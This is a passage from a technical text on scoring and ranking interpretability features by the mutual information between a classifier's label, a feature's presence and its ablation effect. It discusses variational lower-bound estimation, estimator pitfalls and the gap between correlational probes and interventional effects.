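Any effect other than zero shows that the feature is present, so only Δ = 0 leaves its presence in doubt. The second term is therefore P(Δ = 0) · I(Y; Z | Δ = 0). If a present feature never has an effect of exactly zero, then Δ = 0 always means that the feature is absent. The second term vanishes, and

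I(Y; Z, Δ) = I(Y; Δ).

This holds for features 1, 2 and 4, so recording Z separately doesn't change their scores. Feature 3's effect is 0 whether or not it is present, so I(Y; Δ) is 0, but the joint information is 0.254 bits.

Suppose that removing feature 3 changes the score by 0.000001 each time because of a rounding error. Δ then reveals whether the feature is present, so I(Y; Δ) jumps from 0 to 0.254 bits, even though the model behaves practically the same. The joint information is 0.254 bits in both cases. Including Z therefore keeps the measure from depending on whether a negligible effect is exactly zero.

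Exact zeros are especially common with coarse measures of effect. In the aircraft classifier, suppressing eight selected SAE features one at a time flipped no labels. If Δ recorded only label flips, each feature's joint information would equal its presence information on those images.

The two orders give the same total but divide it differently, because any information that presence and effect share goes to whichever comes first. With presence first, feature 1's 0.243 bits split into 0.125 for presence and 0.118 for the effect. With the effect first, the effect gets all 0.243 bits.

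Presence can also provide more information when it comes second. Suppose a feature occurs in 200 positive and 200 negative texts out of 1,000, and the remaining texts are also evenly split. Its effect is +1 in the 200 positive texts and 0 in the 200 negative ones. If presence comes first, it provides 0 bits and the effect adds 0.4. If the effect comes first, it provides 0.236 bits and presence adds 0.164, because presence shows whether an effect of 0 means that the feature is absent, which leaves the label open, or present, which makes the label negative.

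Sporring makes the same point about the corrections people give to a program that outlines objects in images. A correction consists of the pixels a person marks and the labels they give those pixels. Sporring splits the correction's information about the right answer into a term for the choice of pixels and a term for the labels conditional on that choice, and calls this split "order-dependent, not a causal attribution". Redundant information goes to the first term.

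In one example, two possible answers agree on every pixel on the screen and differ only in another image. By a known convention, the person labels the first pixel as background if the first answer is right and the second pixel as background if the second answer is right. The choice of pixel then provides 1 bit and the label provides none. Sporring notes that without a known convention, the choice of pixel wouldn't justify inferring which answer is right. Presence information similarly depends on how features and labels happen to occur together in the chosen texts.

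Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, would remove the dependence on order. For feature 1, that gives 0.062 bits to presence and 0.181 to the effect. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* provides a precedent in SAGE, a method that applies Shapley values to a model's predictive power. If the model predicts the true labels as well as possible and the loss is cross-entropy, each feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the information it adds to different subsets of the other features. The single split that averaging gives is still a convention for dividing shared information.

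No version of the split divides up the causes of the label. Ablation is an intervention, so each value of Δ describes a causal effect on the score for one text, but the conditional effect information measures how closely those values are associated with the label across texts. For example, feature 4 gets 0 bits even though ablating it greatly changes the score in 400 texts, while feature 3 gets 0.254 bits even though ablating it never changes the score. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance by whether intervening on a feature changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes it from statistical association and usefulness for prediction.

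### Rescaled and constant effects

Multiplying all of a feature's effects by the same nonzero number leaves its joint information unchanged. If Feature 1's effects were 0.003 and 0.001 instead of 3 and 1, it would still score 0.243 bits, because you could still tell from the effect which of the two groups a text belonged to.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* states as I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function f. Processing a variable can lose information about Y but never add any. Let X be the pair (Z, Δ), and let f multiply Δ by c. The rescaled pair has at most as much information about Y as the original. Dividing by c recovers the original pair, so the original also has at most as much as the rescaled pair, and the two amounts are equal. The same argument works for any invertible transformation of Δ.

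This means that an approximation to ablation, such as gradient times activation, gives the same joint information if its only error is a constant factor for each feature. With two classes, s can be the score for either class, because switching only reverses the sign of every effect. With three or more classes, the choice can matter, because the effect on one class's score doesn't determine the effect on another's.

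Irreversible transformations may lose information. Taking absolute values turns both of feature 2's effects into 2, which reduces its score from 0.212 bits to 0. Treating feature 1's strong and weak effects as the same would reduce its score to its presence information, 0.125 bits.

Converting an effect from log-odds to probabilities requires knowing where the score started, so changing the output in this way is not a rescaling in this sense. Rankings by size of effect have the same difficulty. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) simulated a million samples in which one feature was two or five times as important as another when measured in log-odds. Measured in probabilities, the ratio was the same when the log-odds varied little, but matched the ratio for yes/no decisions when they varied a lot.

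The second property is that a feature's effect adds nothing beyond presence if it is the same in every text with the feature. Knowing that the feature is present is then enough to know its effect, so I(Y; Δ | Z) = 0. This is why the effects of feature 4 and "film" add nothing.

A simple model such as logistic regression adds up a weight for each word in a text to get the log-odds of "positive". Removing a word always lowers the log-odds by its weight, so every word has a constant effect, and its joint information equals its presence information. The weights affect the ranking only through the labels the model gives. Two words that occur in the same texts receive the same score, even if one has a weight of 5 and the other 0.01.

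Measuring effects in probabilities changes this result for the same model. If a word has a weight of 2 in log-odds, an effect above 0.3 can arise only in a text labelled positive, because removing the word from a text labelled negative lowers the probability by at most 0.3. The effect size now provides information about the label, so the word can score above its presence information. A ranking should therefore be reported with its scale, and it would be sensible to check whether the top features stay the same on the other scale.

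Feature 4 also shows that a feature with a low score isn't necessarily safe to remove. Its effect of +4 multiplies the odds of "positive" by 16, so removing it would flip the label of every positive text that contains it and has a probability of "positive" below 0.94. If most of its 200 positive texts are below that level, removing it would flip more than 100 labels. The joint information is 0 because the feature has the same effect in the texts labelled negative, where the rest of the text outweighs it. The mean signed effect is a better guide for choosing which feature to remove to change the model's behaviour.

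### The older criterion called joint mutual information

In feature selection, "joint mutual information" usually means something else. Yang and Moody proposed the older criterion in 1999 for choosing a small set of useful features from a larger pool. Raynal, Hoffmann and Onnela (2021), in *Cost-based feature selection for network model choice*, describe how it works. The method adds features one at a time. If S is the set chosen so far, a candidate X_k has the score

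J(X_k) = Σ I(X_j, X_k; Y), summed over all X_j in S.

Each term is the information that a chosen feature X_j and a candidate X_k together provide about the label Y. By the chain rule, it equals I(X_j; Y) + I(X_k; Y | X_j). The first part is the same for every candidate, so the criterion favours candidates that add the most information to the chosen features, considered one at a time.

Both measures compute the mutual information between a label and a pair of variables. The older criterion pairs two features, while I(Y; Z, Δ) pairs one feature's presence with its effect. A candidate's score under the older criterion changes as the chosen set grows, whereas a feature's joint information doesn't depend on which other features one has already ranked. The labels usually differ too. Raynal and colleagues wanted to identify which of several growth processes had produced a network, such as one of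 interacting proteins. Their Y was the process that had generated each simulated network, which corresponds to a true label. Their criterion didn't require measuring effects on a trained model's output.

They also adapted the criterion to features that take very different amounts of time to compute, by subtracting a penalty proportional to each candidate's computing time. Across the selection methods they adapted, they could cut computing time by a factor of about 100 with little loss of accuracy. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) still uses the older criterion as a baseline for choosing three variables at a time.

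A more recent measure comes closer because its target is the output of a trained model. For each feature they score, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, identify a small group of other features that depend strongly on it. They divide the information about the model's output that the feature adds to this group by the information that the feature and the group provide together. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the feature adds nothing. "Joint" information again refers to several features together, and the formula contains no ablation effect. Sengupta and colleagues say that their score measures statistical dependence between features and the model's output, not causal importance.

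## Estimating the score with a variational lower bound

The joint information depends on p(Y | Z, Δ), the distribution of the label given a feature's presence and effect. Querying the model doesn't reveal this distribution, because a query gives the label of one text, while p(Y | Z, Δ) describes all texts in which the feature has the same presence and effect. For example, it gives the share of texts that the model labels positive among all those in which "great" raises the score by 0.3. Those texts may have nothing else in common, and nobody can list them all.

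Counting labels in a sample doesn't work either, because Δ is continuous. Suppose feature 4's effects, which were all +4 in the earlier example, varied at random in the fifth decimal place. Each of the 400 texts with the feature would then have its own value of Δ, so grouping texts by Δ would leave no uncertainty about those 400 labels. The estimated mutual information would be 0.4 bits instead of 0.

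The alternative is to fit a decoder q(Y | Z, Δ), which takes a feature's presence and effect and returns a probability for each label. Even an imperfect decoder gives a lower bound on the joint information.

### The Barber-Agakov bound

Conditional entropy is minus the average log-probability of the label, so

I(Y; Z, Δ) = H(Y) + E[log₂ p(Y | Z, Δ)].

Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

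I(Y; Z, Δ) = H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y | Z, Δ)] + E[log₂ (p(Y | Z, Δ) / q(Y | Z, Δ))].

For any given presence and effect, the last term averages to the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q), which is never negative. Dropping it leaves

I(Y; Z, Δ) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y | Z, Δ)].

The bound holds for any decoder. The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between p and q, so the bound is exact only if the decoder matches the true distribution.

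Barber and Agakov derived the bound for noisy communication channels in *The IM Algorithm* (2003). In one of their examples, several mobile phones each send one bit to a base station at the same time, and the base station receives the sum of their signals plus noise. Finding the most probable bits is intractable in general, so they used the bound to compare simple decoders. The bits correspond to Y here, and the received signal to Z and Δ.

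The quantity −E[log₂ q] is the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training, so training an ordinary classifier to predict Y from Z and Δ tightens the bound. For the same reason, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that anyone measuring information with a probe should always use the one that predicts best. A probe is a model that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the activations contain. That concern is weaker here because the decoder's only inputs are two numbers.

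### From texts to a ranking

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, used the bound to estimate how much information the text and the audio of a spoken sentence provide about properties such as sarcasm. They took H(Y) from the label frequencies, trained a classifier to predict the label, and subtracted its cross-entropy on held-out sentences. The same procedure can rank features:

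1. Run the model on every text and record Y. For each feature, record Z, and where the feature is present, ablate it and record Δ.
2. Compute H(Y) from the label frequencies.
3. Split the texts at random into training, validation and test sets.
4. For each feature, fit a logistic regression on the training set, then a more flexible decoder such as a small group of decision trees. Keep the one with the lower cross-entropy on the validation set.
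5. Compute its cross-entropy on the n test texts, −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | zᵢ, δᵢ), and subtract this from H(Y).
6. Repeat with other random splits, average the results, and rank the features, with an interval for each.

Logistic regression models the log-odds of "positive" as a + bZ + cΔ. It can fit feature 1 exactly because the texts fall into three groups (feature absent, weak effect, strong effect) and the formula has three coefficients. With natural logarithms, a = −0.69, b = −1.50 and c = 1.79 reproduce the groups' positive shares of 33%, 40% and 96%.

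A formula that is linear in Δ can underestimate the score. Suppose a feature occurs in 400 of 1,000 texts, with an effect of +2 in 100 of them, −2 in another 100, and 0 in the other 200. The model labels 90% of the texts positive where the effect is +2 or −2, but only 10% where it is 0. It labels half of the texts without the feature positive. The best-fitting c is 0 because the model labels texts positive equally often at +2 and −2, so logistic regression gives an estimate of 0 bits. A decision tree that separates the three values gives the true score of 0.212 bits.

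The separate validation set matters because choosing the better of two noisy test results would bias the score upwards. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also treats the probe with the lowest held-out cross-entropy as the best, because it gives the tightest estimate.

Software for logistic regression often penalizes large coefficients by default. Features with small effects need large coefficients, so the penalty lowers their scores, even though rescaling the effects doesn't change the joint information. Dividing each feature's effects by their standard deviation avoids this.

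Label frequencies slightly underestimate H(Y), by about 0.0007 bits for two evenly split labels and 1,000 texts. If every feature is scored on the same texts, this error is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. The error lowers the estimated score, so the estimate is still a lower bound in expectation, though a single estimate can exceed the true value by chance.

Sampling error in the cross-entropy is usually larger. With exact decoders and 1,000 test texts, the scores of features 1 and 2 each have a standard error of about 0.02 bits. Their true scores differ by only 0.03 bits, so a sample of this size could easily reverse their order. With 10,000 texts, the standard error falls to about 0.007 bits. Repeated splits reuse the same texts, so the spread between splits can understate the uncertainty. It is safer to resample whole texts and compare two features by their difference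 in log-probability on each text.

### Overfitting and negative estimates

A decoder that memorizes its training texts can assign nearly all the probability to the correct label for each one. The estimate computed on those texts then approaches H(Y) for any feature with enough distinct effects, even one that provides no information. On held-out texts, the same decoder often assigns high probability to wrong labels, and the estimate falls below the true value.

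*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) shows this process on simulated data with 4 bits of true information. During training, the estimate from the training data rose past 4 bits with no visible change in the curve, while the held-out estimate rose and then collapsed. The paper recommends reporting the training estimate from the point where the held-out estimate peaks. This reduces underestimation, but the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. For ranking features, the held-out value is the more cautious choice.

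The held-out estimate can be negative, although mutual information cannot. This happens when the mismatch between the fitted and true distributions exceeds the true mutual information, as *ML-PWS* (2025) explains for a similar bound on the information between time series. Suppose a decoder for feature 4 assigns "positive" a probability of 0.8 wherever the feature is present, but the true share is 0.5. Its cross-entropy on those texts is 1.32 bits instead of 1, so the estimate is 0.4 × (1 − 1.32) = −0.13 bits. Barber and Agakov also obtained a few negative bounds, which they left out of their plot.

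A few extreme predictions can have the same effect. If a decoder assigns a probability of 0.001 to a label that then occurs, that text subtracts 10 bits from the total, which lowers the average over 500 test texts by 0.02 bits. This is especially likely with rare features, because the training set may contain only five texts with the feature, all with the same label. Limiting how close the probabilities can get to 0 and 1 helps.

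Replacing a negative score with 0 still gives a valid lower bound for that feature. But doing this on each split before averaging removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so uninformative features end up with positive scores.

### How loose bounds change the ranking

A decoder can also be underconfident. Suppose that for feature 2, a decoder assigns 0.7 to the more common label in each group of texts with the feature, but the true probability is 0.9. Its cross-entropy on those texts is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.637 bits. If it is exact for the other texts, the bound is 0.4 × (1 − 0.637) = 0.145 bits. This is 0.067 bits below the true value of 0.212 bits. The gap equals the divergence between the true distribution and the decoder's, 0.168 bits, times the feature's frequency of 0.4.

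If a decoder for feature 1 does not use the effect but gives the correct share of positive texts with and without the feature, its bound equals the presence information, 0.125 bits.

| Feature | Decoder | Lower bound | True joint information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 1 | Uses only presence | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 2 | Exact | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 2 | Assigns 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.212 |

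Feature 1 has a higher true score than feature 2, but with the weaker decoder it ranks below feature 2, whichever decoder feature 2 has. Each number is a valid lower bound, but sorting features by their lower bounds may not sort them by their true scores. Using the same kind of decoder for every feature doesn't fix this. Logistic regression gives the exact score for features 1 and 2, but it gives 0 bits for the feature whose strong effects in either direction go with positive labels.

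Pimentel and colleagues report a real case. They estimated how much information BERT's representation of a word provides about its part of speech, and did the same for a simpler representation that is the same wherever the word appears. The word can be identified from BERT's representation, so BERT's must provide at least as much information as the simpler one. But its estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) describes a similar artefact, in which unequal bias in two lower bounds pushes the estimated ratio of two information values above 1, although the true ratio cannot exceed 1.

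Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that maximizing the bound also maximizes the mutual information in the neighbourhood of one input. This supports using the bound to explain a single input, but the guarantee does not cover a global ranking, which compares different features over a whole dataset.

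The best protection is to make the gaps small. Abdelaleem and colleagues increase the capacity of their estimator until the estimate stops rising. The equivalent here is to make the decoder more flexible until no feature's held-out score improves. They also found that the amount of data required depends mainly on the number of underlying dimensions the two variables share, not the number observed, which should limit the data needed for a decoder with a single continuous input.

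A variational bound can give stable estimates and still be loose. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) tested three types of estimator on simulated data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, matching the internal representations of two protein language models. All three types gave stable estimates across random seeds and ranked the signals correctly, but recovered much less information than the data contained. An estimator that received only the data's position along the true signal direction recovered 98.7% and 93.3% of the information. They point out that this estimator had both fewer dimensions and privileged information, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

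They recommend that, before relying on an estimator, one test whether it can recover a known signal. For a feature ranking, one can keep the measured effects, simulate labels from a chosen p(Y | Z, Δ), and check how much of the known information the decoder recovers.

### What the effect adds to presence

To estimate the conditional effect information I(Y; Δ | Z), it is tempting to fit one decoder on Z and Δ, fit another on Z alone, and subtract the second bound from the first. But the result equals

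I(Y; Δ | Z) + (gap of the presence bound) − (gap of the joint bound),

which can be too high or too low. Suppose the presence decoder for feature 3 assigns "positive" a probability of 0.7 in texts with the feature, when the true share is 0.85. Its bound is 0.219 bits instead of 0.254. If the joint decoder is exact, subtraction credits the effect with 0.035 bits, although feature 3's effect is always 0.

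Pimentel and colleagues had this problem when they estimated how much information context adds beyond a word's identity. The true value cannot be negative, but their estimate could be, and they had no remedy. Yadavalli and colleagues also subtract two classifier-based estimates. They found that audio provides about ten times as much information as text about sarcasm and emotion, and 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence is a question. A weak text classifier would make audio appear to add more than it does, which is partly why they fine-tuned all the weights of large pretrained models.

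Sentences are too varied for an estimate based on counts, but presence has only two values, so one can estimate I(Y; Z) directly from the table of labels and presence, without a decoder. Subtracting this estimate from the joint bound gives a lower bound on the conditional effect information, up to sampling error. Counts slightly overestimate I(Y; Z), by about 0.0007 bits with two labels and 1,000 texts, which makes the bound slightly more conservative.

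If the joint decoder also uses label frequencies for texts without the feature, those texts cancel out, leaving

P(Z = 1) × [H(Y | Z = 1) − cross-entropy on texts with the feature].

So the decoder needs only texts that contain the feature. If 1% of texts contain it, a sample of 1,000 will have about ten. One can estimate the part in brackets by collecting more texts with the feature, as long as they are typical of such texts, and estimate P(Z = 1) from the original sample.

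### Many features and few texts

When a ranking covers thousands of features, some will score highly by luck. Suppose 10,000 features each occur in half of 1,000 texts and are unrelated to the label. Their presence information, estimated from counts, averages about 0.0007 bits, but the highest estimate is typically about 0.011 bits. A feature present in 1% of texts can score no more than that if the labels are evenly split, so a rare but decisive SAE feature could rank below a common one that carries no information about the label.

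Held-out evaluation prevents the upward bias in each feature's average estimate, but selection still favours features whose estimates are high by chance. In the study of protein models, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found a similar problem with a statistic based on the layer with the highest estimate, because picking the maximum of several noisy estimates inflates the result. The statistic's coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) across seeds was between 0.54 and 14.2. When they compared groups at one fixed layer instead, it was between 0.06 and 0.34.

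One safeguard is to choose the top features on half of the texts and report their scores from the other half. Another is to shuffle the labels across texts, repeat the whole procedure several times, and see how high the best score gets by chance.

The scores may also depend on the sample size. Abdelaleem and colleagues compute the estimate on all the data, then on halves, thirds and smaller parts. If the estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an infinite sample. Otherwise, they advise reporting that the estimation failed. In a test on 16,384 pairs of noisy images of the same handwritten digit, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits.

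### Binning, nearest neighbours and contrastive bounds

The simplest alternative to a decoder is to divide Δ into bins and count the labels in each. Wide bins lose information by treating different effects as the same, while narrow bins make chance differences look like information. For a feature present in 400 of 1,000 texts, ten bins add about 0.006 bits to the estimate on average, even if the effect is unrelated to the label. Calculating each bin's label frequencies from training texts and evaluating them on test texts makes binning another decoder, so the lower bound applies again.

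Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. Ross published one in 2014 for one discrete and one continuous variable. For each text, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest effect among texts with the same label, then counts the texts of any label whose effects lie within that distance. If the effect is informative, few of the counted texts have other labels.

*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie et al., 2018) used Ross's method to rank the features of loan applications by their mutual information with whether the borrower fell behind on payments. The paper calls this "joint mutual information", although each score compares one feature's value with a true outcome. The top features matched those with the largest weights in a logistic regression.

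In a feature ranking, Δ is 0 in every text without the feature, which would make many distances zero. The method therefore works better when applied only to texts with the feature, with the presence information estimated from counts. On average, the method can overestimate or underestimate the true value, whereas a held-out decoder can only underestimate it.

Contrastive estimators use the fact that if two variables are related, real pairs look different from shuffled ones. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) uses this approach to avoid binning gene activity. It trains a function f, called a critic, to give high values to real pairs and low values to shuffled ones. The Donsker-Varadhan bound then states that

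mutual information ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs).

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If f = ln[q(Y | Z, Δ)/P(Y)], the average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, so the second term is 0 and the first is the Barber-Agakov bound. With only a few labels, a decoder's probabilities add up to 1 by construction, so shuffled pairs aren't needed. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) presents contrastive bounds as a workaround for continuous outputs, where we can't simply sum over labels.

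Shuffling adds a source of error. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues changed how they formed the shuffled pairs for critics they had already trained, the scores rose by 0.30–0.35 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 0.07–0.15 between random seeds. In one case, two runs with identical code, data and seed gave −0.064 and 0.623. Repeating the run on two machines with different graphics processors reproduced both values exactly.

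All these methods require a new fit for each feature. *ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) presents a single network that, after training on many synthetic distributions, estimates mutual information directly from a set of samples. On 40 standard tests, its average error was 0.092 nats with 1,000 samples each, compared with 0.195 for the best competitor, and 0.060 nats with 10,000 samples. Some of these tests have up to 100 dimensions and are much harder than the case of one effect and one label. Still, 0.092 nats is 0.13 bits, four times the difference between features 1 and 2. Fitting a logistic regression to two numbers also takes little compute, so ALICE would save less here than when it replaces a neural estimator.

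### Theoretical limits and usable information

Some well-known results suggest that mutual information can't be measured reliably. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that if a method gives a lower bound with 99% confidence for any distribution, its bound from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. This is because large mutual information can depend on very rare events, and an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in the sample.

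For 1,000 texts, the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. This limit hardly matters here, because the mutual information is at most 1 bit for a classifier with two labels and at most 15.6 bits for a language model choosing among 50,000 possible next words. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that accurate estimation is impossible in general, using an example in which a rare event carries an enormous amount of information. That cannot happen with two labels, because a rare feature's effect can add very little information.

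Even when H(Y) is small, the label could depend on the tenth decimal place of Δ in a pattern that no practical decoder would find. The true joint information would then be high, and no sample of realistic size could rule out such a pattern. We can therefore certify that a feature's score is at least some value, but we can't certify that it is low unless we assume that p(Y | Z, Δ) changes smoothly with Δ.

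Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, suggest changing the target. They choose a family V of allowed decoders and define the usable information from X to Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any decoder in V achieves, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without access to X. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that V allow a decoder to disregard X. With X = (Z, Δ) and V the set of logistic regressions, the feature with effects of +2, −2 and 0 has exactly 0 bits of usable information. The gap is no longer an error but a consequence of the definition.

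Under this definition, processing a variable can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with a label as the original text, but decrypting it makes the label much easier to predict. Similarly, replacing Δ with its absolute value raises the usable information of the feature with effects of ±2 from 0 to 0.212 bits for logistic regression, although it cannot raise the joint information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for internal representations, which can contain a lot of information about a label but little usable information if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form. Anyone who ranks features by usable information should therefore report the decoder family and the scale of Δ with the scores.

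Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from a finite sample with a known margin of error, provided V isn't too complex. The margin is wide in practice. If every decoder assigns each label a probability of at least 1%, then at 95% confidence with 10,000 texts, one of the margin's two terms alone is 0.36 bits, more than the joint information of any of the four features. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to an agent with limited data and possibly wrong assumptions. Under this definition, an additional observation can make the agent more uncertain on average.

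For most rankings, it is reasonable to use a flexible decoder and treat the result as a lower bound on the joint information. Usable information is preferable if the decoder is meant to represent a real limit, for instance that the people reading the explanation can only use simple relationships.

### Earlier uses of the bound

*Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2016) introduced the bound to feature selection. It showed that many older criteria, including Yang and Moody's joint mutual information, rely on two independence assumptions that contradict each other except in unrealistic cases. Its method adds features one at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the true label.

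One of Gao and colleagues' decoders is naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent given the label. Its bound is exact only if the data meet that assumption. Adding a feature cannot reduce the true mutual information, but it sometimes reduced their bound because the decoder fitted the larger set less well. When this happened, the algorithm started again with the remaining features.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, applied the bound to the output of a trained model. Their method, L2X, trains an explainer network to select k features for each input. If S is the selected set and X_S the values of those features, the objective is

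maximize I(X_S; Y), where the explainer chooses S from the input X.

The distribution of Y given X_S is unknown for the same reason as p(Y | Z, Δ), so Chen and colleagues replace it with a decoder q and maximize E[log q(Y | X_S)]. They leave out H(Y), which is the same for every explainer. They use a single network that takes the whole input with the unselected features set to zero, because a separate decoder for each possible set of features would be impractical.

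Selecting a set is a yes/no choice for each feature, which gives no slope for gradient-based training to follow. L2X replaces the choice with a continuous approximation known as the Gumbel-softmax trick. It adds random noise Gᵢ to the logarithm of each feature's selection probability pᵢ and computes

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

At a low temperature τ (0.1 in the L2X experiments), nearly all the weight falls on one feature. L2X draws k such weight vectors and takes the largest weight for each feature, which approximates selecting up to k features. It multiplies the input by these weights and trains the explainer and the decoder together. After training, explaining an input takes one pass through the explainer, whereas LIME requires thousands of runs of the original model.

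L2X uses the bound to learn which features to select for each input, while a ranking by I(Y; Z, Δ) uses it to score each feature separately over a whole dataset. L2X's decoder receives the values of the selected features but no ablation effects. Because L2X's explainer receives the whole input, it can encode the label in which features it selects.

Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used the bound to learn the importance of words across a whole dataset. Their method, VMASK, gives each word in the vocabulary a probability of staying in the text, and a random mask removes words accordingly during training. If M is the masked text and X the original, the objective is

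maximize I(M; Y) − β I(M; X).

The first term favours keeping words that help predict the label, the second favours removing everything else, and β sets the balance between them. Chen and Ji use a decoder to get a lower bound on the first term. They use an upper bound on the second, based on how far the mask's probability of keeping each word is from one half. The complete expression is therefore a lower bound on the objective. They train the masks with the Gumbel-softmax trick.

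VMASK uses the classifier as the decoder and trains it together with the masks to predict the true label. Chen and Ji tested VMASK with three kinds of network on seven text datasets and report that it improved accuracy and interpretability. But the learned word probabilities explain only the classifier trained with them.

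## Whether informative features are the ones the model uses

Of the four features compared earlier, feature 3 has the highest joint information, although ablating it never changes the model's score. Critics consider this a flaw because they want an explanation to list the features a model relies on, and a feature that often appears alongside those can rank just as high. The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) calls mutual information insufficient for identifying causal features. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* gives the example of sky, which appears in many pictures of planes but may not be what makes a classifier output "plane".

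One reply is that associations are worth knowing when auditing a model. Suppose a bank's model refuses most applications that mention a certain district, because applicants there have lower incomes. Deleting the district's name changes no decision, so a ranking by effect would leave the name out, but an auditor checking for discrimination would want to see it. Chen and colleagues also treat information as the goal, since their ideal explainer favours the features most informative about the model's response.

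Defenders can also point out that the chain rule partly separates such cases, since all of feature 3's joint information is presence information. But a constant effect also adds no information beyond presence. If ablating feature 3 lowered the log-odds by 4 in every text that contains it, its two terms would stay the same, even though the model would now rely on it heavily. Telling the two situations apart also requires the mean absolute effect.

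### Firing patterns and the effects of interventions

People usually choose SAE features by how their activations vary with some behaviour, then steer or ablate those features to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that activation patterns do not, in general, determine what such an intervention will do.

For example, suppose a model has two internal activations, and the second is 0 in every collected text. The output could equal the first activation, or the first plus five times the second, and both formulas would give the same results on these texts. But raising the second activation by 1 would leave the output unchanged under the first formula and raise it by 5 under the second.

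The general result is that if an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they don't vary across the observed texts, no statistic computed from unmodified runs can establish the size of its effect, or even its sign, unless we restrict how the output may depend on the activations. This applies to correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages and probe coefficients. It also applies to presence information, because Y and Z both come from unmodified runs, but not to Δ, because measuring Δ requires an intervention.

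Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of the typical steering change lay outside the variation observed in their data. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No evaluation group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations in each group varied in at most ten directions. Larger and more varied samples would cover more directions, so the result partly reflects how little of the activation space a realistic dataset covers.

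Association can also mislead where the activations do vary. To measure by how much, Guo and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict the output from one feature's activation. They multiplied the probe's slope by the change the intervention makes, and compared this prediction with the intervention's attribution, which they compute from the model's gradients:

attribution = E[u(a) · ∇F(a)].

Here a is the vector of activations, u(a) is the change the intervention makes to it, and ∇F(a) is the slope of the output. For zero ablation, this is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. The difference splits exactly into three terms:

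probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

- The Stein residual arises because a line fitted across prompts can be steeper or flatter than the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is linear in the activations.
- The omitted-variable term comes from other activations that rise and fall with the feature but that the intervention leaves alone. If two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first alone does nothing.
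- The edit-gradient covariance arises when the intervention makes larger changes in prompts where the output is more sensitive. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change in every prompt, but can be large for ablating features that rarely fire.

The omitted-variable term is the critics' complaint in algebraic form. It is how "dull" gets credit for the work of "boring".

The experiments used four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a statistical importance measure that allows for dependence between features, to choose features on 7,063 prompts. They then measured the features' effects on the log-probability of the answer in 1,755 other prompts.

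| Model | Feature-task pairs | Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign for ablations: gradient | Correct sign for ablations: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

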